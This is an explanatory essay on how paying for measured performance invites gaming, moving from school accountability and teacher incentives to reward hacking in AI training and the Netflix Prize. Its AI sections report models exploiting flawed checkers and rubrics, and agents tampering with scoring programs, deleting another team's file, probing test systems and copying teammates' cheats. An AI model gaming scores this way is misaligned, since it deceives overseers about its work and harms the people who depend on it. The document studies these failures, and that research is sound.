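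A prize for exceptional scores therefore gives a large school little reason to try. A hospital would create the same problem if it promised firms a bonus for 90% accuracy but tested some on 100 cases and others on 1,000. A firm whose classifier is right for 85% of patients would win the bonus about one time in ten if tested on 100 cases, and almost never if tested on 1,000.

Noise also puts schools at a disadvantage when they have to meet several targets at once. To win an award in California, a school had to improve overall and in every sizeable ethnic or disadvantaged group. Kane and Staiger compare this to tossing a coin for each group and rewarding only the schools that get heads every time. Among the smallest schools, the most diverse were little more than half as likely to win as the least diverse, although their scores had grown slightly more (36.0 points against 33.4). A hospital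 would create the same problem if it required a classifier to reach a minimum accuracy in each of four patient groups. If a good classifier had an 80% chance of passing in each group, and the results were independent, it would pass in all four only 41% of the time.

An early version of the federal No Child Left Behind Act would have required schools to improve every year, but Congress rewrote the rule. In North Carolina, a state that others envied, the share of pupils proficient in mathematics rose from 55% to 70% between 1994 and 1999, and reading improved too. But fewer than 2% of the state's schools improved in both subjects for five years running, so the rest would have failed under the original rule.

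Kane and Staiger's main remedy is to pool several years of results. Compared with one year's score, a carefully weighted average more than doubled the share of the variation in later performance that they could predict. A simple average usually achieved over half of that gain. They also recommend judging small and large schools separately and paying small schools less for a given improvement, because small schools' scores are less reliable. The formula for linear pay with a risk-averse agent similarly implies paying less for a given improvement on a short test.

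### Pupils near the pass mark

The final version of No Child Left Behind judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a standard called proficiency. Each school therefore faced a small threshold contract for each pupil, and it gained most from giving extra teaching to the pupils for whom that teaching was most likely to turn a fail into a pass.

Suppose a pupil's score varies by about 5 points from one sitting to another, and extra lessons raise the expected score by 1 point. For a pupil expected to score exactly the pass mark, the lessons raise the chance of passing from 50% to 58%. For one expected to fall 10 points short, they raise it only from 2.3% to 3.6%. A teacher who wants more passes should spend the time on the first pupil, even if both would learn equally much. The lessons would also add little to the chance of passing for a pupil expected to score 10 points above the mark,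 who is already very likely to pass.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compares Chicago fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when a new law first attached consequences to it, with fifth-graders who took it a year earlier, adjusting for each pupil's third-grade scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest. A similar reform by the city in 1996 had the same effect. The required standard differed between grades and years, and teachers seem to have shifted their attention towards whichever pupils were close to it.

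The comparison is between successive groups of pupils, not randomly chosen ones, so something else may have changed in the same year. But a general improvement in teaching would not easily explain why the weakest pupils missed out under two separate reforms. A longer or more reliable test would not have helped these pupils. With less noise in the scores, a pupil far below the pass mark would have had even less chance of a lucky pass, so the teacher would have had even less reason to spend time on them.

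### Coaching and cheating

Teachers can also raise scores by preparing pupils for the format of the questions. Kane and Staiger cite an old example from New Jersey, where 86% of pupils could add decimals arranged vertically, but only 46% could add them side by side. For subtraction, the figures were 78% and 30%. If the test always uses the vertical layout, a school can get a high score without teaching much about decimals, and testing more pupils would make the score more precise without fixing this problem.

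Researchers can detect coaching by comparing results with a second test that carries no rewards. In Kentucky, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose four times as much on the state's own test as on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils. The tests emphasised different skills, so coaching does not explain the whole gap. However, when researchers asked Kentucky's teachers what explained the higher scores, over half named familiarity with the test as important, and only 16% mentioned broad improvements in knowledge.

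Kentucky's teachers also moved their time between subjects. The state tested science in fourth grade and mathematics in fifth, and teachers spent much more time on each subject in the grade where it was tested. The multitask model predicts this shift when tasks compete for the same hours.

North Carolina is a counterexample, since its pupils gained about as much on the federal test as on the state's. But it is weaker evidence that the bonuses worked, because the gains were no faster after the state introduced financial rewards in 1997 than before.

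Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for signs of this in Chicago, using the answers that pupils in grades three to seven gave to each question between 1993 and 2000. Their method combines two signs. The first is a jump in a classroom's scores one year followed by a fall the next, since pupils who had really learned more would keep most of the gain. The second is a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to the same run of questions, or pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same few answers on every sheet, which would produce both signs.

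Neither sign of cheating proves much alone, since a good teacher can produce a large gain and pupils who had the same lesson may make the same mistakes. In most classrooms the two signs were unrelated. If they had been unrelated everywhere, only one classroom in 400 would have been in the top 5% on both. Jacob and Levitt found far more, and from the excess they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because the method misses subtler cheating, such as allowing extra time.

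Cheating became more common in Chicago's weaker classrooms after the city raised the stakes of its tests in 1996. It began to put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored below a cutoff. Weaker classrooms had the most to lose, and cheating changed little in stronger ones. The city later retested more than a hundred classrooms under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method had flagged, but hardly at all in those with large gains and ordinary answer patterns. This is unusually good confirmation for a purely statistical method.

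### Two randomised trials that disagree

These studies of American schools relied on whatever policies states and cities adopted. Two trials in poorer countries assigned rewards to schools at random, which makes it much easier to tell what the rewards caused.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in Kenya, half of which took part in a prize scheme for two years. Schools competed for the highest or most improved results on the district's exams, and teachers in winning schools received prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's pay. The scheme gave pupils who missed the exam a very low score, so a school could not gain by keeping weak pupils at home.

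In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the district exams than pupils in the other schools. On a separate exam that carried no reward, they showed little sign of a gain. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare for the exam. The score advantage disappeared after the prizes ended.

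*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial in 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of the schools received a bonus of 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' average scores beyond the first five. In half of these 200 schools the bonus depended on the teacher's own pupils, and in the other half on the whole school. The average bonus was only about 3% of annual pay.

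After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by between 0.1 and 0.2 in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. They did better both on questions that tested understanding and on those that tested routine skills, and weak and strong pupils gained broadly similar amounts. As in Kenya, teachers were absent as often as before. But they reported giving more homework and more classes outside school hours.

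The trials disagree partly because they used different unrewarded measures. The Kenyan trial used different exams in the same subjects, which is a good way to detect coaching, while the Indian trial used different subjects, which is a better test for neglect. Pupils who read better can also learn more science from a textbook, so the unrewarded subjects could improve without any extra teaching. In the multitask model, paying for one task is much safer when the tasks help each other in this way.

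The tests differed too. The Kenyan schools competed on established exams that teachers already knew how to prepare pupils for. In India, outsiders set and marked a new test that included questions that are hard to answer by rote, so coaching probably raised scores less than in Kenya.

The payment rules also differed. A Kenyan teacher shared a prize that depended on every colleague's work and on other schools' results, so one teacher's extra effort did little to change the chance of winning. An Indian teacher earned more for each additional point, which is close to linear pay above a baseline. Within the Indian trial, bonuses for a teacher's own pupils and bonuses for the whole school worked about equally well in the first year, but the individual bonuses worked better in the second. This is weak evidence that the payment rule mattered, but the two trials differ in so many ways that nobody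 can say which difference mattered most. A buyer can still copy the Indian scheme's outside test with unfamiliar questions, its reward for every point, and its check on something that earned no bonus.

### Paying people for what their phones suggest

None of these schemes adjusted its scoring rule to account for gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart proposed setting a formula's weights so that it predicts best after people have manipulated their scores. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried such a method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

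Researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, like the apps many Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan. Each week the app offered a reward, such as up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if it guessed from a person's phone use that they had a high income. Making more calls doesn't raise a person's income, so any change in behaviour was gaming.

The experiment first measured how easily people could change each habit. In some weeks the app paid a random amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Texts were very easy to manipulate. Paying one cent per text led people to send about 25 more a week, while paying the same amount for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Some people were also much better at gaming than others, with the top tenth finding it at least twice as easy as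 the bottom tenth.

As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the inflation from gaming grows with the square of the weight *β*, the amount a person earns for each unit of a behaviour. Gaming raises the payment by *γβ*²/*c*, where *c* measures how hard the behaviour is to change and *γ* is the person's skill at gaming. The damage comes from differences in *γ*, which make a skilled gamer look like a high earner. Unlike the ordinary rule, the robust rule accounts for these differences.

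For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 for each text received, and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. Because the formula squares the weight, the smaller deduction reduces the error from gaming texts sent by a factor of nearly 14.

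How much people gamed the rules depended on what they knew. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in an online appendix that some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to try different numbers of calls and texts. People who didn't see the formula changed their behavior in the wrong direction more often than the right one. Among those who did, about three quarters of the estimated changes were in the direction that raised their pay, although few were individually statistically significant. For the income rule, the cost estimates imply that the average person should have sent about 11 fewer texts a week. People who saw the formula sent about 17 fewer, with a standard error of 11.

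The next table shows how far the payments typically were from what each person's true characteristics would have earned. It combines the income rule with rules for intelligence and several other traits.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with no reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

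Showing people the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule before publishing it would have limited the increase to 9.3%. With the formula shown, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance. The robust rule was only 2% worse than the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to game.

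The result is encouraging, but both rules were inaccurate. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so the rules made large errors even when people behaved honestly. The model also predicted that the ordinary rule's error would rise to $7.78 once people saw the formula, far above the $4.64 observed. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was much closer. The model is therefore better for choosing between rules than for forecasting how much gaming will increase their errors.

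Two simpler remedies did worse than the robust rule in simulations based on the experiment. One drops the behaviours that are easiest to change, which also discards useful information. The other, common in industry, refits the rule each time people adapt to it. This took about four rounds to come close to the robust rule, and further rounds made the refitted rule worse.

Measuring the costs took thousands of weekly payments, which few buyers could afford. Björkegren and colleagues therefore also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how easily Kenyans could change each behaviour. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs, although an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported 0.75. Even so, an income rule based on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the predicted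 improvement. The guesses did not help for intelligence. A rough idea of what is easy to fake can therefore be much more useful to a buyer than none, but it is not reliable.

### From teachers to model vendors

The findings on noise also apply to a hospital buying a classifier, because they depend on sampling and not on anything particular to teachers. The hospital can make its average more reliable by adding test cases, whereas a school can't add pupils for that purpose. But the hospital should draw the cases from many clinics and days, or they will share errors caused by local conditions, as pupils' scores do when a dog barks outside during a test.

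The threshold problem applies only partly to vendors. A teacher can choose which of many pupils to help, but a vendor delivers one classifier, and if the contract pays for overall accuracy, no single patient has a pass mark. The vendor will still work on whichever cases are easiest to improve. A separate pass mark for each patient group would bring back the problem from Chicago, because a vendor would have little reason to work on a group far below its mark.

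The cheating in Chicago depended on teachers having access to the answer sheets. A hospital that runs its own secret test prevents that fraud, but not a leak of the questions. It could also use Jacob and Levitt's method to check whether a classifier gets hard cases right and easy ones wrong, which may mean that the vendor had seen some of the answers.

Professional norms probably make the results from schools better than those a software market would produce. Many teachers care about their pupils and would do much of the work for a flat salary. They also have reasons not to cheat that are unrelated to pay, and most Chicago classrooms showed no sign of cheating. A commercial vendor has less reason to do unpaid work and may have fewer scruples about gaming. According to a VoxEU column, private firms rarely tie pay to objective measures of performance, even though supporters of school incentives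 said they were copying business. The Indian teachers could count on their salaries and earned about 3% more from their scores, while a threshold contract may put a vendor's whole fee at risk. Chicago's experience suggests that stakes that high would increase gaming, but none of these studies measured that effect.

Schools also repeat their tests every year. This gives teachers time to learn what the test rewards, which may be one reason coaching is so common. Repeated testing also helps expose false gains, because researchers can check whether scores fall back a year later, as Jacob and Levitt did, and it lets a district average several years of scores to reduce noise. A hospital that buys a classifier after one test gets no later scores unless the contract requires a second test, on new cases, before the final payment.

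## Experiments on AI systems trained to raise a score

Researchers can train copies of an AI system on different scores and compare the results. This is close to sending the same pupils through the same school year twice under different payment rules, which nobody can do. In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question several times, a program or another model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

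Training of this kind resembles the hospital's contract because the developer sees the score but not how the model arrived at its answer, and because the score usually stands in for something harder to measure. But the model isn't paid and can't decline the job, so the developer need not leave it a profit. It also has no labelling costs to save by doing less work, and nobody negotiates the size of its reward. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about budgets, rents and risk. They are much better evidence about distortion, because the researcher can often measure true quality alongside the score throughout training.

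### A learned score pushed too far

Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this prediction becomes the target. Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of the humans and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict which answers the large model would score higher. They could then raise a proxy's score and measure how the true score changed.

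In the simpler of their two methods, the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grew, true quality rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. True quality then followed the curve

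*d*(*α* − *βd*),

which peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger proxies allowed a higher peak, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size, so a developer could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

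The fall in true quality probably came from systematic mistakes in what the proxies had learned, although errors with very thick tails could also cause one. Ordinary noise can't explain it, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis shows that true quality keeps rising under stricter selection when quality and errors are both normally distributed. The labels also contained no random errors, since the answer with the higher score from the large model was always labeled as better.

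Random errors in the labels seem to do less damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with *M* comparisons and a cap of *K* on the KL divergence, the gain in true quality can be at most roughly

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log *M*}),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of quality among answers. The developer is in effect picking the best of the answers it has compared, so the gain grows as slowly as the best score among many classifiers. The same shape fitted their experiments with both clean and noisy labels. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 25%. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation adds nothing to the ceiling and risks the kind of fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

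### Why true quality rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall geometrically. They represent a system's behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible behaviours fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, much like the arrows in Baker's model of distorted scores.

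Training on the proxy first moves the system in the direction of the proxy's arrow. If the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. When the system reaches a face of the shape, it can only move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, the true reward falls.

For example, suppose a chatbot's answers can vary in accuracy *x*, from 0 to 1, and in padding *y*, from 0 to 2. The proxy is *x* + 0.5*y*, but the true value is *x* − 0.2*y*. Starting from zero, training raises both accuracy and padding until accuracy reaches its limit, when *y* is 0.5 and the true value is 0.9. After that, only more padding can raise the proxy, and the true value falls to 0.6 by the time *y* reaches 2. In Baker's model, the firm's rising costs limit how much of each action it takes. The chatbot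 has no such costs, so training continues until padding also reaches its limit.

The geometry also suggests when to stop. If the proxy's arrow has length *L* and the system moves at an angle *φ* to it, the proxy rises by *L* cos *φ* per unit of distance. Suppose the developer knows only that the true arrow lies within an angle *θ* of the proxy's. In the worst case, the true arrow is at an angle of *φ* + *θ* to the direction of travel, and the true reward starts to fall when this exceeds 90 degrees. The developer should therefore stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below

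*L* sin *θ*.

In the chatbot example, *θ* is about 38 degrees and the rule stops training at the peak of 0.9.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards, such as grids in which a system has to reach a goal. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so most of the proxies were safe to optimise fully. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops early enough to be safe for the worst true reward within the angle *θ*. If each unit of padding had added 0.2 to the value instead of subtracting 0.2, the same rule would have stopped the chatbot at a value of 1.1 when it could have reached 1.4. The rule is also not guaranteed to prevent a fall if the developer underestimates *θ*.

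### Random and systematic errors in a checker

To test directly how noise differs from distortion, researchers need a score whose errors they control. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can mark these sums perfectly, the researchers could deliberately introduce errors into the checker and still measure the models' true accuracy. With a working checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

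| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at about 64% |
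| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls below 1% |

The figures for the two keywords come from Gupta and Joshi (2026), who review 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers*. The keywords had different effects because different text normally accompanies them. The model could put "Certainly" at the start of an ordinary solution, so it could still do sums, but training put little pressure on it to improve. The word "python" came with computer code and made-up output, and training reinforced that pattern until the model no longer solved the sums.

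Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm because the models learned to avoid the rejections. When the checker rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to write answers whose language the detection program misidentified.

A checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to the damage it caused. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results.

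When a checker's errors are purely random, the theory closely matches that of a threshold contract. If the checker passes a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the average reward for a right answer is 1 − *a* − *b* higher than for a wrong one. When this difference is positive, it equals the total variation distance between the verdicts on right and wrong answers, which determined the hospital's budget. A smaller distance makes the contract more expensive and training slower. If 1 − *a* − *b* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers.

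Some models still learn well despite a great deal of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. But a Llama model's performance collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another experiment, with a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Noise can therefore reduce performance, especially when the developer can't train for longer.

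Checkers with accidental flaws show the same pattern. One AI judge accepted answers that only sounded like the start of some reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, a set of programming tests that passed some wrong programs raised the training score by 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems. The model never learned to produce more of those wrong programs.

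Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a scoring error depends mostly on whether the AI model can find and repeat whatever triggers it. Baker's economic model implies something similar, since an error that no action can exploit doesn't change which actions the score rewards. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

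Using a perfect checker occasionally can help. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step largely prevented a stall, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. A buyer who relies on spot checks therefore needs to know how bad the fault in the main score is. Even with frequent checks, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct work.

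### Medical answers scored by a checklist

For many questions, no program can tell whether an answer is right, so developers often use a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should include. An AI judge marks each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the effects of training a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters) this way on medical questions.

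The trained model's answers received two scores, both on questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on each question's own checklist, the type of score that training raised. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. The model never trained on the doctors' criteria. The table gives averages over three training runs.

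| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, each of which must be complete | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, with one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the proposed repair | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model's answers were four times as long, though a developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the model had improved. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Two AI judges that were given no checklist also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about 66% of comparisons and the other in about 94%.

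The paper mainly blames the use of a weighted sum of checklist items as the reward. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about emergency care and is much easier to produce. The researchers checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit the key advice, name one extra item and still get a higher reward. This is the multitask problem again, with easy items displacing hard ones even though the checklist includes both.

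ProRubric sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group counts only if the answer satisfies all its items and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, naming an extra item added 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and recommending a needless high-risk test subtracted 5.8 points instead of adding 0.3.

The repair recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material still raises it, and the answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's. Putting every item into a single group prevents trading one group off against another, but it didn't raise appropriateness any further and lowered coverage to 33.5. With a single group, all the answers to a question earned the same reward in about two thirds of cases, so the model could learn nothing from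 those cases. California's schools faced a similar difficulty when they had to meet every target at once.

The weighted sum is a plausible cause, since shortening the answers or changing the weights hardly helped in the control experiments. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour restored appropriateness only by stopping it from learning. Under the same scoring rule, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue but rose by 16 in writing. An AI judge scored both measures, so the results are not evidence about real patients.

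The best medical result came from training the model to imitate a published set of answers, without any reward. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, although the model's score on a medical exam fell by nearly 6 points.

### Several rewards at once

A weighted sum can cause the same problem even when every part is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Li, Woo and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

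| Reward | At least one of four attempts correct | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

When the two rewards were added together, the model stopped working through the problems and started guessing. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained this way just answered 1. The correct answer is 4.

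Li and colleagues use a simple model to show why this happens. Suppose a guess is always short and is right with probability *η*. A worked solution is short with probability *η* and right with probability *η* + (1 − *η*)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how reliably the work succeeds. If each reward is worth one point, guessing earns more by

(1 − *η*)(1 − *ρ*).

This is positive unless one of the probabilities is 1. If *η* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.9, a guess earns 1.1 points on average and a worked solution earns 1.01, although the solution is right 91% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that the average path of training leads to guessing even if the model solves most of the problems at first.

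Giving brevity less weight often failed to fix the problem. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the rescaling makes a brevity reward of 0.1 count as much as one of 0.5. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the model in the table still scored only 21.3%. Another experiment replaced the brevity reward with a deliberately flawed one that went to any negative answer. A weight of 0.1 on that reward was safe for this model but ruined a smaller one.

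The method in the last row, called gating, gives a full point for a correct short answer, half a point for a correct long one, and nothing for a wrong one. It lowered the success rate by about five percentage points and shortened the answers by 44%. Gating also worked for computer programs, where the second reward was for speed. Adding the two rewards together cut the success rate from 59.3% to 35.0%, while with gating it was 59.5%.

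A hospital could copy this by paying a bonus for a fast classifier only if it also meets an accuracy target. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner couldn't make a bonus depend on the builder's care, because nobody could measure it. Gating requires a reliable measure of the main goal, and it would not have fixed the faulty checkers in the arithmetic experiments.

### How often deployed agents cheat

Companies now sell models trained by reinforcement learning as agents that carry out whole tasks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often these agents cheat. The test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant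 five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

The table shows part of the range. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

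| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models. It could not account for the gap between 4% and 50%. The spread among Google's models shows that a buyer can't judge a model by its developer.

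Cheating can inflate a benchmark score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating (such as looking up a published solution).

Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's own computer systems. A contract clause that forbids cheating may likewise push it towards methods that are harder to detect. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

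Cheating rates for agents working alone may also poorly predict the rates in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's submissions. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated too. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

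A firm that used such a team of AI agents to build the hospital's classifier could deliver a gamed score without anyone at the firm intending it. The hospital would be safer if it kept its test cases from both the agents and the firm's staff.

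## Observation of prize contests, leaderboards and pay-per-result contracts

Some buyers already pay for measured performance. Netflix offered a prize for a better way to predict film ratings, and the website Kaggle has since run hundreds of similar contests. AI developers compete for places on public leaderboards, and some vendors of customer-service software charge only for the cases the software resolves. Unlike AI systems in training, the people in these schemes have costs to recover and can decline to take part. Nobody ran the same scheme twice under different rules, so it is hard to say what another contract would have produced. The evidence on cheating is also limited to the cases someone noticed, because undetected cheating looks like a good result.

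### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a system that could predict its customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own program, Cinematch. Customers rated films from one to five stars, and the contest used the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error was 0.9525, so a winner had to reach 0.8572.

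The Netflix Prize rules (Netflix, 2006) combined a threshold contract with a tournament. Once a team passed the target, every team had 30 days to submit further entries, and the lowest error won. Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year for reducing the previous winner's error by at least 1%. Entry was free. A winner had to explain the method, hand over the code and let Netflix use it.

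Netflix gave contestants about 100 million ratings to train on, and 2.8 million customer-film pairs whose ratings it withheld. It split these pairs at random into a quiz set and a test set of about 1.4 million each, without revealing which pairs were in which (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). It posted every entry's quiz score on a public leaderboard but awarded the prizes based on the test scores, so that contestants could not win by tuning their systems to the leaderboard.

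Contestants did use the leaderboard for tuning. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describe a method called linear quiz blending, which uses quiz scores to decide how much weight to give each of many sets of predictions. Squared error makes this possible. If *x* stands for a team's predictions and *y* for the *n* hidden ratings, then

*n* × RMSE² = Σ*x*² − 2Σ*xy* + Σ*y*².

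The team can estimate Σ*x*² from its own predictions and work out Σ*y*² by submitting a couple of entries that predict the same rating for every film. The team can then use each further score to calculate Σ*xy*, which a standard regression needs to find the best weights. The 2006 rules allowed one entry a week, though a contestant's account, *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, mentions one a day. At one a day, a team could have collected about 1,000 scores before the contest ended.

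All this tuning seems to have inflated the quiz scores very little, because a leaderboard based on 1.4 million ratings is hard to overfit. The winning system had an error of 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set, a gap of 0.0013. But Cinematch, which nobody had tuned to either set, had a gap of 0.0011, so the quiz set was probably slightly easier. If it was easier by the same amount for both systems, tuning accounts for only about 0.0002 of the winner's gap, compared with a total improvement over Cinematch of nearly 0.096.

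On July 26, 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, submitted its final entry 20 minutes before a rival called The Ensemble. The Ensemble was slightly ahead on the public leaderboard. On the test set, the errors were 0.856704 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and 0.856714 for The Ensemble. Under the rules, errors were rounded to four decimal places, so the teams tied, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted first.

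Even with 1.4 million ratings, the test was too noisy to show which of the two systems was more accurate. If their predictions typically differed by 0.05 stars, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.00004, four times the gap. The $1 million therefore went to one team, while an equally good team received nothing. The choice of winner mattered greatly to the contestants but hardly at all to Netflix, which would have bought an equally accurate system either way.

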